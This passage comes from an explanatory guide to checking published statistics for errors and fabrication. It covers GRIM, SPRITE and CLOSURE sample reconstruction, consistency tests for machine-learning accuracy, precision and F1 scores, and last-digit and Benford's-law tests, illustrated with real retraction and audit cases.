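The lab released its data while the critique was still under review. Anaya (2017) wrote in *Statistical infarction* that this was the first time a data set had become public after granularity tests had raised concerns. Anaya and the other two critics found no evidence of fabrication, but they found a worrying number of missing, unusual and logically impossible answers. In its report, the lab attributed most of the impossible means to sample sizes that were wrong because diners had skipped questions. Anaya replied, in a comment on *Pizzagate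 gets even more ridiculous* (Gelman, 2017), that many groups were larger than the papers had stated, which skipped questions cannot explain. The critics also reported some mistakes in their own earlier analysis.

Another reader objected there that impossible means were a distraction, because the lab's head, Brian Wansink, had openly described searching the data for publishable results. That would have made the findings worthless, the reader argued, even if every mean had been correct. Anaya agreed that this was the more serious fault but suspected that researchers who search data this way also report their numbers carelessly, so granularity tests could help identify them, if only roughly. Anaya called this only a hypothesis, and the pizza papers are a single case in its favour. Wansink went on to have 13 papers retracted, according to Lab News' *The dangers of data dredging*.

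### When a possible mean fails

As GRIM spread, people began to use it on numbers it does not fit. The commentary *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (July 2026) lists five conditions that a checker should confirm first: the individual scores are whole numbers, the reported mean is their simple average, the sample size is correct for that particular mean, the number of decimals is known, and so is the rounding rule.

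Age is a common source of error. Researchers may record it in completed years or calculate it from dates of birth, which gives fractions, and papers seldom say which. *Statistical heartburn* left out age, height and weight for this reason. Brown and Heathers sometimes had to guess whether responses were whole numbers. They reasoned that people asked how many inches they stood from a live tarantula probably answered in whole inches, but that someone invited to offer up to five dollars might well offer $1.50.

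One public dispute concerned scores that averaged several ratings. Arnaud Wisman and Ilan Shrira had published experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal, and a critic, John Sakaluk, flagged several of their means as impossible. Wisman and Shrira answered that each attractiveness score was the average of two or three ratings. Possible means were therefore spaced 1/(2N) or 1/(3N) apart, which made some of the flagged means possible.

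Weighted means can fail GRIM for a similar reason. Survey researchers often give some respondents more weight than others to make a sample resemble the population. If two people answer 4 and 5 with weights of 1.3 and 0.7, the weighted mean is 4.35, which cannot be the ordinary mean of two whole numbers. Means that a statistical model has adjusted, for example for differences in age between groups, need not follow the steps either. GRIM does not apply to weighted or adjusted means, so failing it is no evidence of an error.

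Even a correctly reported sample size can make a GRIM result misleading, because many papers give only the total and not the size of each group. scrutiny's *GRIM* discusses a study of 40 people in two groups with means of 5.3 and 4.71. If each group had 20 people, 4.71 would be impossible. But 17 people can average 4.71 while the other 23 average 5.3, and splits of 19 and 21 or 16 and 24 would also work. Missing answers are harder to deal with in averaged scales. A participant who answers two of three questions gets a score in halves while everyone else's is in thirds, so the total no longer moves in the expected steps. Brown and Heathers accept that this can cause GRIM to flag correct means, though they came across it only once in the data they obtained.

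A missing final zero can change the result of a GRIM test. Sixteen whole-number scores can have a mean of 3.4 but not 3.40, because the nearest possible means, 54/16 = 3.375 and 55/16 = 3.4375, both round to 3.4 at one decimal place and neither rounds to 3.40 at two. A spreadsheet that drops final zeros prints 3.40 as 3.4, so a checker has to look at the rest of the table to see how many decimals the paper reports.

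The commentary recommends a stricter rounding rule than Brown and Heathers use. Its example is a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a whole-number scale. The nearest possible means are exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which most people would round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The commentary counts the reported means as failures, although "borderline" ones. Brown and Heathers accept an exact half rounded in either direction, so both means pass under their rule. The journal later retracted the trial, but over broader concerns about its data and p-values, so the retraction does not settle which rule is better.

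Exact halves occur only when the sample size is a multiple of 8, but they are frequent with 40 people. In that case, 60 of the 100 possible two-digit endings pass under the lenient rule, compared with 40 under the strict one, so the test loses considerable power. The lenient rule still seems better for anyone about to post a public comment, since a flag that depends on how someone rounded a half is poor grounds for calling a result impossible.

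## SPRITE and other methods that rebuild a sample from its summary

GRIM and GRIMMER don't account for the limits of the rating scale, and neither shows what the answers behind a mean and an SD looked like. The critics of the Food and Brand Lab often found odd pairs of means and SDs, so they began to reconstruct the missing answers. Their method, SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques), searches for a set of answers that fits the reported mean, SD, number of people and range of the scale.

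### Moving answers in pairs

The ten ratings from the GRIMMER example, with a mean of 3.50 (a total of 35) and an SD of 0.97, are convenient here too. On a scale from 1 to 7, SPRITE could find a matching sample like this:

1. Start with any ten answers that add up to 35, such as five 3s and five 4s. Their SD is 0.53, which is too small.
2. Pick two answers, raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1. The total stays at 35. If a 4 becomes a 5 and a 3 becomes a 2, the SD rises to 0.85.
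3. Repeat until the SD matches. If one 3 now becomes a 4 and another becomes a 2, the SD is 0.97 and the search stops. The sample is 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5.
4. Start again with other random choices, and collect the different samples that turn up.

Raising an answer x by 1 and lowering an answer y by 1 changes the sum of squares by 2 × (x − y + 1). The SD therefore grows when the two answers move apart and usually shrinks when they move towards each other. Heathers introduced the method in the HackerNoon post *Introducing SPRITE and the case of the carthorse child*, which gives a median time of 7.37 milliseconds to find one sample of 20 answers. Hundreds of reconstructions take a few seconds.

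### Limits set by the scale

Suppose a paper reports that 20 people gave a mean rating of 6.50 on a 1–7 scale, with an SD of 1.61. The total would be 130, so the mean passes GRIM. The sum of squares would be 894, which is even like the total, so the SD passes GRIMMER. But people who average 6.50 are nearly all at the top of the scale. Together they are only 10 points short of twenty 7s, and the SD is largest when as few people as possible account for those 10 points. One person can be 6 points short, by answering 1, and another can be 4 points short, by answering 3. The SD of eighteen 7s, one 3 and one 1 is

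√( (18 × 0.5² + 3.5² + 5.5²) / 19 ) = √(47/19) = 1.57

so no sample has an SD of 1.61. A general formula gives a quick upper limit for n people with mean m on a scale from a to b:

largest SD = √( n/(n − 1) × (m − a) × (b − m) )

For yes/no data, where a is 0 and b is 1, this is the DEBIT formula. Here the general formula gives a limit of 1.70, which is too high because an SD that large would require one and two-thirds people to answer 1. Jung and colleagues are developing a separate test, TIDES, based on how a scale's limits constrain the SD for a given mean.

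SPRITE alone could not have proved that the sample was impossible. It would have raised the SD to 1.57 and then found no pair of answers that could raise it further, but a random search can fail by chance even when a solution exists. An SD of 1.50 for the same 20 people is a better example. It is below the maximum and passes both GRIM and GRIMMER, yet no sample has it either. The squares of the missing points would have to add up to 48. Splitting the 10 points into 6 and 4 gives 52, two 5s give 50, and the next largest result is 46, from 6, 3 and 1. Possible SDs therefore jump from 1.47 to 1.54. SPRITE would keep stepping over this gap, and the user could not tell whether a longer search would help.

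### Listing every sample

Two later programs find all the samples that fit, so an empty list proves that there are none. The ten ratings with a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 0.97 have exactly four on a 1–7 scale. Each row below shows how many people gave each answer:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
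| C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can tell from the summary which of the four samples is the real one. But if the summary is correct, at least seven people must have answered 3 or 4, because that is true of all four samples.

The first of these programs was CORVIDS (complete reconstruction of values in a Diophantine system), which Katherine Wood and Sean Wilner released in January 2018. It treats the counts in such a table as unknowns in three equations, for the sample size, the mean and the variance (Wood, 2018, *CORVIDS*). The equations are Diophantine, meaning that their solutions must be whole numbers. The program finds one solution and a set of changes that lead to all the others. In the example, replacing three 3s and a 5 with one 2 and three 4s turns sample A into sample B. Both sets of four answers add up to 14 and their squares to 52, so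 the mean and SD stay the same. To allow for rounding, the program repeats the calculation for every possible mean and variance close to the printed ones.

Wood tried CORVIDS on an experiment with six groups, a scale of only 1 to 3, and available raw data. The program took about two minutes in total and found a single solution for each group, all of which matched the raw data. Wider scales and larger samples take much longer and usually have many solutions.

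CLOSURE (complete listing of original samples of underlying raw evidence), devised by Nathanael Larigaldie, is newer and faster. The method builds samples one answer at a time and abandons a partial sample once it can no longer reach the right total and SD. According to *closure-core 0.1.0*, a language model, Claude 3.5, wrote most of the fast version by translating Larigaldie's code into another programming language. The software's introductory page, *unsum*, credits CORVIDS as the first complete method but describes it as often prohibitively slow.

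Jung (2026) warns in the manual *Package {unsum}* that CLOSURE can take seconds, minutes or longer to run, and that its results may not fit in a computer's memory. The number of possible samples grows very quickly. In the manual's examples, 25 people with a mean of 2.9 and an SD of 0.5 on a 1–5 scale have only four possible samples, while 70 people with a mean of 3.5 and an SD of 1.7 have 2,492. With 120 people and a 1–7 scale, the second example produces over 17 million samples, containing more than two billion individual answers. Someone who only needs to know whether the numbers are possible can have CLOSURE stop at the first sample it finds.

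Calculating the largest possible SD first is still worthwhile. Jung's example of a very demanding run has 156 people on a 1–7 scale, with a mean of 3.81 and an SD of 3.09. The formula above limits that SD to 3.00, so CLOSURE would find no matching samples.

### The child with sixty carrots

SPRITE can also show that reported numbers, though possible, could only come from a strange-looking sample. Heathers first demonstrated this on another Food and Brand Lab paper, about giving vegetables attractive names. Medical Xpress' *Attractive names sustain increased vegetable intake in schools* (2012) described the paper's first study as a test of "X-ray Vision Carrots" on 147 pupils aged 8 to 11 in five schools. The paper reported that 45 children in a control group, whose carrots had no special name, took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with an SD of 19.9.

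Because a child can't take fewer than zero carrots, an SD as large as the mean requires some children to have taken a great many. Heathers used SPRITE to build 500 samples with a minimum of zero and no maximum, and recorded the largest helping in each. These suggested that a child had taken about 60 carrots. According to the HackerNoon post, Heathers then bought baby carrots and weighed 60 of them, which came to about three quarters of a pound for small carrots and more than a pound for large ones.

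The figure of 60 is typical of the random samples, but it is not a strict minimum. Solving the formula for the top of the range gives

largest helping ≥ m + (n − 1) × s² / (n × m) = 19.4 + 44 × 19.9² / (45 × 19.4) = 39.4

so at least one child took 40 carrots or more. In a sample where nobody took more than 40, about half the children would have taken few or none and the others nearly 40 each. That would be at least as odd as one child with 60, but a random search seldom produces such a lopsided arrangement.

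In February 2018 the lab issued a correction saying that the children were 3 to 5 years old and in daycare, and that the carrots were "matchstick carrots", about a quarter the size of a baby carrot. Sixty of those equal fifteen baby carrots, which is a large helping for a small child but not an absurd one. The correction also changed the size of the control group from 45 children to 64. Heathers had warned that the reconstruction might rest on a bad assumption, and its assumption about the size of the carrots was wrong.

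The suspicion about the paper was still justified. Elsewhere in the same table, the average child took 17.1 carrots, ate 11.3 and left 6.7, although 11.3 and 6.7 add up to 18.0. Dropped carrots cannot explain this, since they would make the sum too small. The data released with the correction also showed that at one of the seven sites, 17 of the 21 control children had exactly 10 carrots and all 12 children in another group had exactly 20, perhaps because someone served them by the spoonful and estimated the number. Reconstructing samples from a mean and an SD could not have revealed these repeated counts. The journal later retracted the paper.

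### Deciding what counts as strange

Heathers calls samples with most answers at the two ends of the scale "horns of no confidence". Jung's horns index measures this pattern by dividing a sample's variance by the largest variance the scale allows. The index is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 1 if half the people choose each extreme, and 0.5 if equal numbers choose each point on a five-point scale.

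The example in *unsum* has 130 people with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9 on a 1–5 scale. CLOSURE finds 5,359 possible samples, with horns indices from 0.849 to 0.943. The index depends only on the SD and the sample size, so the samples differ on it only because the reported SD is rounded. The list of samples does add information about their shape, showing that on average 115 of the 130 people answered 1 or 5.

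Whether that is suspicious depends on the question. It would be very odd if people were rating how comfortable a chair is, but less so if they were judging a policy that divides the country. Likewise, an SD above the mean is normal for the number of cigarettes people smoked yesterday, because most people smoked none. Samples with many answers at one end of the scale may also be genuine, but *rsprite2*, a version of SPRITE for the statistical language R, suggests looking for such floor and ceiling effects because they can make a finding spurious.

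The share of SPRITE samples that look odd depends on how the program picks its starting samples and its pairs, so 450 odd samples out of 500 do not mean that the real data had a 90% chance of looking odd. Listing every possible sample does not solve this, because the list counts each sample once, however likely honest answers would be to produce it. The safest conclusions are those that hold for every possible sample, like the seven people who answered 3 or 4, or the child with at least 40 carrots.

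Whether a result is impossible depends on the scale. If the 20 people with a mean of 6.50 had used a scale from 0 to 7, seventeen 7s, a 6, a 5 and a 0 would give the reported SD of 1.61. On a scale from 1 to 7, allowing half points would not make that SD possible, because the limit of 1.57 applies to fractional answers as well as whole ones. If a paper reports the lowest and highest answers people actually gave, Jung recommends entering those instead of the ends of the scale, because they narrow the possibilities further.

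### A possible sample need not be a real one

*unsum* calls CLOSURE "the ultimate consistency test", because the statistics are consistent if it finds even one sample. This applies only to the numbers the user enters. A sample that matches one group's mean and SD does not show whether the p-value is right, or whether two questions answered by the same people are related as the paper reports. Some newer methods include more of these constraints. In a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Lortz extends the random search to the results of ANOVA, which compares several means, and regression, which predicts one variable from others. The program repeatedly changes a candidate data set to bring it closer to the published results. It is meant to supply plausible data when the originals are unavailable.

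None of these methods can show that anyone collected the data. Even in Wood's test, where each group had only one solution and it matched the researcher's file, the match shows only that the printed summaries agree with the file, not where the file came from. SPRITE automates the procedure in a story Heathers used to explain it. In the story, a researcher is disappointed that all 20 people answered 3, and secretly changes the answers in pairs, one up and one down, keeping the mean at 3 until the SD looks realistic.

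## Accuracy, precision and recall in machine-learning tables

AI agents mostly run machine-learning experiments, so their tables contain accuracies more often than ratings from 1 to 7. Accuracy is the share of test items a model gets right, so GRIM applies unchanged, with possible values 1/N apart for N items.

### One run or several

HumanEval, a widely used test of programming ability, has 164 problems. Solving 133 of them gives a score of 81.1% and solving 134 gives 81.7%, so no single run can score 81.4%. Only 165 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal are possible scores, so an arbitrary percentage has about a 16% chance of passing this check. The check suits papers such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which scored one deterministic answer per problem on HumanEval+, an extended version of the test.

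Many papers average several runs instead. Five runs make 820 attempts, so about 82% of one-decimal percentages become attainable. 81.4% is still impossible, because 667/820 is 81.3% and 668/820 is 81.5%. But two runs with 133 and 134 correct answers do average 81.4%, so a checker has to know how many runs there were. A second decimal would restore most of the lost power, since only about 8% of two-decimal percentages are possible with 820 attempts. As with other means, a long table also helps, since ten invented one-decimal averages of five runs would all pass only about 14% of the time.

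*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) shows how evaluation details change the step size. It drops one HumanEval+ problem because the exported official test rejects every answer, even the reference solution, and it samples eight answers to each of the other 163. The average over these 1,304 attempts can take any one-decimal value. But pass@8, the share of problems that at least one of the eight answers solves, remains testable because it moves in steps of 1/163.

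Readers can also detect some mix-ups from the number of problems. A model that solves 133 of 163 problems scores 81.6%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 164 gives that score. The misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn about usually pass consistency tests, but 81.6% would fail if an agent copied it into a table of single runs on the full 164 problems.

Recent papers on AI benchmarks describe impossible scores that have innocent explanations. *sudo L7* (2026) reports a test of coding agents in which 19 models made three attempts at each of 60 tasks. One model's pass rate did not match a whole number of passes out of 180, and the paper concludes that the leaderboard had counted fewer attempts for that model. The benchmark leaves out an attempt if repeated grading never produces a valid result, but the leaderboard does not show how many attempts were left out. *What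 Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) found that some robot-control scores may be unattainable in a single pass over the test set because researchers had averaged several passes. It rounds such scores to the nearest attainable one, which is reasonable for comparing methods but would also hide a typing error or an invented score.

### Several scores from one table

Accuracy alone is a poor guide when one kind of item is rare. A spam filter that never flags anything is 90% accurate if a tenth of the emails are spam. Researchers therefore report other scores too, and the relationships between the scores restrict their possible values much more tightly than the granularity of any single score does.

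Suppose a paper tests a filter on 100 spam emails and 900 ordinary ones. It reports a recall of .87 and a precision of .75. Recall is the share of the spam that the filter catches (medical papers call it sensitivity), and precision is the share of flagged emails that really are spam. Recall requires 87 hits, because 86 would give .86 and 88 would give .88. With 87 hits, a precision of .75 requires 116 flagged emails, since 115 would give .757 and 117 would give .744. The remaining 29 are false alarms, and the whole table follows:

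| | Flagged as spam | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 spam emails | 87 | 13 |
| 900 ordinary emails | 29 | 871 |

Machine-learning researchers call this table a confusion matrix. The filter classifies 87 + 871 = 958 of the 1,000 emails correctly, so its accuracy must be .958. If the paper reports .940, at least one number is wrong. GRIM would not detect the inconsistency, because 940 out of 1,000 is a possible score.

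This check also remains much more useful on large test sets. With 100,000 emails and the same share of spam, many tables fit the rounded values, but all of them have an accuracy between .957 and .959.

Sometimes a paper does not give the make-up of its test set. Specificity, the share of ordinary emails that the filter leaves alone, can then help. If s is the share of spam, then

accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × specificity

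Accuracy therefore always lies between recall and specificity, and a reader can solve for s:

s = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

The filter's specificity is 871/900, or .968, so the share of spam in the test set is s = .010/.098, or about 10%. If the paper described a test set with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, these scores could not have come from that test set.

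### Searching for a table that fits

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

For the spam filter, F1 is 174/216, or .806. A reader who has only this F1 and an accuracy of .958 cannot read off the number of hits. Fazekas and Kovács (2024), in *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems*, describe a general way to search for it. Trying every combination of hits and correctly unflagged emails becomes slow above roughly 10,000 items, so their method tries each possible number of hits and solves every score's formula for the number of correctly unflagged emails. It carries the rounding interval through the calculation, so each formula gives a range. The scores are consistent if, for at least one number of hits, these ranges share a whole number.

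| Hits tried | Correctly unflagged, from accuracy .958 | Correctly unflagged, from F1 .806 | Shared whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 871.5 to 872.5 | 872.47 to 872.73 | None |
| 87 | 870.5 to 871.5 | 870.99 to 871.25 | 871 |
| 88 | 869.5 to 870.5 | 869.50 to 869.77 | None |

No other number of hits works, so accuracy and F1 are enough to recover the whole table. An F1 of .805 would have been impossible. The search takes one step per item in the smaller class, so it is practical for test sets with millions of items.

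Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, a free software package that carries out these tests. It covers 20 scores for yes/no classification, as well as problems with more than two classes. It also checks three measures of numerical prediction. For example, the mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. General guidance has begun to mention these tests, and *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) cites both this package and GRIM.

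### Averages of scores

Small data sets often have no separate test set. In cross-validation, researchers split the data into, say, five parts called folds, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. They can then add up the five confusion matrices and compute each score once, or compute each score for every fold and average the results. The two methods usually give similar results. In an example from Fazekas and Kovács, the accuracy is .8290 either way, F1 is .7443 or .7427, and precision is .7606 or .7465. Papers often leave out which method they used because the choice hardly affects their conclusions, but it matters a great deal for a consistency test that is sensitive to the third decimal.

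If the confusion matrices from all folds are summed before the scores are calculated, the test for a single matrix still applies. Averaged scores are harder to test because each fold has its own unknown matrix. Five folds with ten positive and ten negative items each allow on the order of ten billion combinations. Fazekas and Kovács use integer linear programming, a standard method for checking whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions. It works for accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity), but not for precision or F1, whose formulas are not linear. If a paper does not report how many positive items each fold contained, the program tries every possible way of distributing them across the folds. *Enumerating the k-fold configurations in multi-class classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) extends this listing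 to more than two classes.

The gap for F1 is unfortunate because many papers use the score. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Of the 97 papers on classification, 63% used F1, the most common score, and 39% used accuracy. Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code, so a reader usually cannot check how F1 was averaged.

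Averaging over classes can also make a correct F1 score look wrong. A macro-average is the plain mean of the scores for each class. If ordinary emails count as a second class, the spam filter has a macro-averaged precision of .868, recall of .919 and F1 of .891. The mean of the two classes' F1 scores need not equal the F1 calculated from their mean precision and recall, so a checker who puts .868 and .919 into the usual formula gets .893 and wrongly flags the reported .891.

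According to the documentation for the mlscorecheck package, a failed test shows with certainty only that the scores did not come from the presumed procedure. Fazekas and Kovács emphasise that their tests cannot produce false positives, but the reader often has to guess the procedure, and a wrong guess can flag a sound paper. When the averaging method is unknown, it is safer to test the scores under both methods and flag them only if they fail both.

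### What the tests found in published work

The largest application has been to programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Researchers have long compared these programs on the same 20 test images. Each photograph shows a bright disc on a dark background, and the background makes up about 30% of the pixels. The background contains no vessels, so including it raises the score. A program that labels 95% of the disc's pixels correctly would be 96.5% accurate over the whole image. In most papers, researchers did not report which pixels they had counted.

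Fazekas and Kovács tested the 100 most cited papers under both assumptions, and about 30% had scores that fitted neither. For the rest, the arithmetic showed whether background pixels had been counted. Papers that counted them reported higher scores, so researchers had been ranking programs on figures that were not comparable. Recovering this missing fact about the method is a better use of the tests than looking for people to blame, because it allowed an earlier study by Fazekas and Kovács to correct the ranking.

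A second case involved predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The data set has only 38 premature births among 300 records, yet several papers reported almost perfect predictions. Another team reimplemented the methods of eleven papers and concluded that the authors had probably added artificial examples of premature birth before splitting the data into training and test sets, so near-copies of the same record appeared in both.

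Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion about one of these papers from its printed scores, an accuracy of .9447, a recall of .9139 and a specificity of .9733. None of the 918 ways to distribute the 38 original cases over five folds can produce these scores. With the 244 cases the paper had after adding artificial ones, the program found an arrangement that fits. That match alone is weak evidence, because there were about 2.6 million arrangements to try and the one it found is bizarre, with two folds made up almost entirely of premature births. The formula for s gives better support, because it puts the share of premature births at .0286/.0594, or 48%, which is the share in the enlarged data, while the original data contain 13%. The formula is only approximate for averages over folds, but that could hardly explain the gap between 13% and 48%.

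In simulations of this mistake, the test flagged 71% of cases when the scores had four decimals, and fewer when they had two or three. It does much better on typing errors in papers with a single known test set. For two collections of skin images, it caught nearly every one-unit change in the last digit of accuracy when the scores had at least three decimals.

Fazekas and Kovács also tried the method on ten highly cited papers about recognising skin cancer, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had between one and three inconsistent sets of scores each, which look like typing errors. In the sixth, all 20 sets failed, even when Fazekas and Kovács tried other readings, such as swapped columns. The seventh reported scores averaged over both classes and weighted by class size, which always makes recall equal to accuracy. The paper mentioned the weighting,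 and the inconsistencies disappeared once Fazekas and Kovács allowed for it. They still count the scores as inconsistent with the usual definitions. This is a fair warning against comparing the scores with those in other papers, but the numbers themselves may be correct.

In an earlier audit, *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) used an older program, DConfusion, on 2,456 results from 49 papers about predicting software bugs. They could not check 715 of the results because the papers reported too little. Of the rest, 262 (15%) were inconsistent, spread over 16 papers. Some of these may be false alarms, since Fazekas and Kovács object that DConfusion ignores averaging over folds and does not carry rounding errors through the calculation. Shepperd and colleagues allowed for small rounding differences, but that does not help if scores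 were averaged in a way the program does not expect.

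## Digit distributions

Unlike consistency tests, which compare reported numbers with one another, digit tests count how often each digit appears in one position, usually the first or the last. They are plausibility tests, so they need a model of how often each digit should appear in genuine data. First and last digits follow quite different models, and plenty of genuine data fit neither.

### First digits and Benford's law

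In many collections of numbers, nearly a third begin with 1 and fewer than one in twenty with 9. Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford found it again in 1938 in data ranging from rivers to newspaper figures. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d):

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
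| Share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Steady growth produces exactly these shares. A city of 100,000 people that grows by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to reach 200,000, and its population begins with 1 throughout. It takes only 1.1 years to grow from 900,000 to a million. Growing tenfold takes 24.2 years, and the population begins with 1 for 30.1% of that time and with 9 for 4.6%.

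*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) lists growth of this kind among the sources of the pattern, along with quantities such as city sizes, which have many small values and a few enormous ones. Diekmann (2004), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, cites two proofs by Theodore Hill. One shows that numbers drawn from many randomly chosen distributions approach Benford's law under certain conditions. The other shows that Benford's law is the only distribution of digits that stays the same when the units change, say from acres to square metres.

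Benford's law works best when the numbers span several powers of ten. Data with a narrower range can depart from it without being suspicious. For example, adult heights in centimetres nearly all begin with 1, and a rating from 1 to 7 can never begin with 8 or 9.

### Last digits

Benford's law also covers later digits, but their distribution quickly becomes nearly uniform. The second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%, while the fourth digit is 0 in 10.02% and 9 in 9.98%.

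Last digits of fine measurements, including heights, are nearly uniform when the measurements spread over enough units. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* gives the example of a radioactivity count of 5179. Repeating the count might give 5118 or 5134, so the last two digits are mostly chance. For bell-shaped data, an SD of five units brings the frequency of every final digit within 0.2 percentage points of 10%. Heights in whole centimetres meet this condition, with an SD of around 7, but the coffee ratings, with an SD of about 1.2, do not.

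Suppose a lab reports 200 weights to a hundredth of a gram. Each last digit should occur about 20 times:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 12 | 18 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| Difference from 20 | −8 | −2 | −3 | +5 | −1 | −4 | 0 | +14 | +6 | −7 |

The chi-square test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The squares here add up to 400, so

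χ² = 400/20 = 20.0

The test has 9 degrees of freedom, because the total of 200 fixes the tenth count once nine are known. The p-value is .018. The 34 sevens contribute 9.8, nearly half of the statistic.

Even when last digits are perfectly random, each count typically differs from 20 by about 4, and roughly one honest set in fifty gives a chi-square of 20.0 or more. Testing other digit positions as well makes a false alarm more likely. A result of 20.0 is a reason to ask how the lab weighed its samples.

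An unusual pattern of last digits may have an ordinary cause. A scale that measures in steps of 5 grams produces only 0s and 5s, and people round, as the heart-failure patients did when they reported their own weight. But an instrument can explain only some patterns. In *In Press at Psychological Science*, Yu, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) examined three experiments on how much hand sanitizer Chinese factory workers used. The original paper described a scale accurate to 5 grams, yet 8.4% of the weights in the first experiment were not multiples of 5. The original researchers replied in a correction that someone may have used finer scales at times. That would explain why some weights were not multiples of 5, but not why those weights tended to end in 3 or 7.

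The other two experiments used a scale accurate to a hundredth of a gram. In one, 1,600 last digits gave a chi-square of 43.45. In the other, the last digit was 6 about three times as often as 3. Yu and colleagues also tested unrelated data sets measured in grams, including weights of soup and bullfrogs, and found uniform last digits in all of them, so weighing itself is unlikely to explain the uneven digits.

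In *Number-Bunching*, Simonsohn (2019) then tested entire values, because the same weights recurred suspiciously often. The test shuffles the decimals among the observations, preserving the frequency of every decimal, and counts how often values repeat. For the last experiment, fewer than one shuffle in a million produced as much repetition as the real file. The sanitizer paper's first two authors asked for its retraction, but nobody established where the numbers had gone wrong.

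### Can people invent random digits?

A last-digit test can only detect invented numbers if the person inventing them favors some digits over others. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data Fabrication*, asked people to make up random three-digit lottery numbers. Many did not use the digits equally often. Among 8,280 invented digits, 1 was the most common, followed by 2 and 3, and 5 was the rarest. People who used the digits evenly in one position did not necessarily do so in another.

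The participants who made up the lottery numbers were trying to be random. Somebody who fabricates a measurement has to think about the leading digits, which give the number a believable size, and probably pays little attention to the last one. Real fabrications could therefore be easier to detect than the lottery numbers. However, the participants' digit preferences did not correlate strongly with each other, so there is no standard human pattern to look for.

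The Office of Research Integrity has used the test in misconduct cases. Walter and Richards, in *Using Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, describe a visiting scientist at a US government laboratory who ran out of supplies and made up radioactivity counts from rough estimates. The last digits of 252 questioned counts gave a chi-square of 27.1 (p about .001), compared with 11.33 (p about .25) for 222 unquestioned ones. The scientist admitted the fabrication when confronted with the evidence.

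Comparisons with genuine data are valuable because the uniformity of last digits is an assumption, even where it seems obvious. Pitt and Hill, in *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, had an unusually good comparison because they had years of notebooks from one laboratory in which ten people had used the same cell counter. Each digit was expected to end about 515 of one person's 5,155 counts, but 2, 5 and 9 each appeared more than 700 times and 4 only 335 times, giving a chi-square of 456.4. The chi-square for 2,942 counts by the other nine people was 16.0 (p = .067). Pitt and Hill concluded that the first person had not obtained the data in the same way as the others. The last digits of the nine colleagues' counts of cell colonies were, if anything, too even, with a chi-square of 1.65. Only about four honest sets in 1,000 are that even, so odd results can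 also turn up in data that nobody suspects.

In both investigations, the analysts already had a suspect. The results show that some fabricators leave very clear traces, but they don't show how many leave none.

Diekmann tested first digits as well. Students in statistics courses in Bern invented four-digit regression coefficients (estimates of how strongly one variable depends on another) to support the claim that higher unemployment benefits prolong unemployment. In the first two experiments, 10 students produced 100 coefficients and 13 produced 130. Their first digits did not differ significantly from Benford's law (p = .223 and .054), but their second digits did (p = .001 and .005). In a third experiment, 14 students invented 882 coefficients, enough to test each student separately:

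| Digit position | Students who deviated significantly from Benford's law |
|---|---|
| First | 3 of 14 |
| Second | 10 of 14 |
| Third | 12 of 14 |
| Fourth | 13 of 14 |

The students evidently favoured small first digits without any help. The overall trend is hard to dismiss, but some of the individual results are shaky because three students supplied only 20 to 26 coefficients, or two or three per digit, too few for a dependable chi-square test.

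The first digits of 1,457 genuine coefficients from a sociology journal deviated significantly from Benford's law (p = .007), mostly because there were too many 5s. A first-digit test would have flagged these genuine coefficients and passed the coefficients invented in the first two experiments, although the genuine sample was also much larger, which made small deviations easier to detect.

The working paper reports a chi-square of 7.115 on 9 degrees of freedom, with p = .524, for the second digits of the published coefficients. The correct p-value would be .63. The same statistic and p-value appear earlier in the paper for a test with 8 degrees of freedom, where they match, so this looks like a copying error that leaves the real second-digit result unknown. Diekmann also states, however, that no digit's share was off by more than 2.2 percentage points. Diekmann and Jann (2010) later wrote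 in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection* that it is very doubtful that the law can separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

Someone who knows Benford's law can also fabricate numbers that follow it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) addresses traders who deliberately imitate the pattern in customs declarations.

### The car-mileage data

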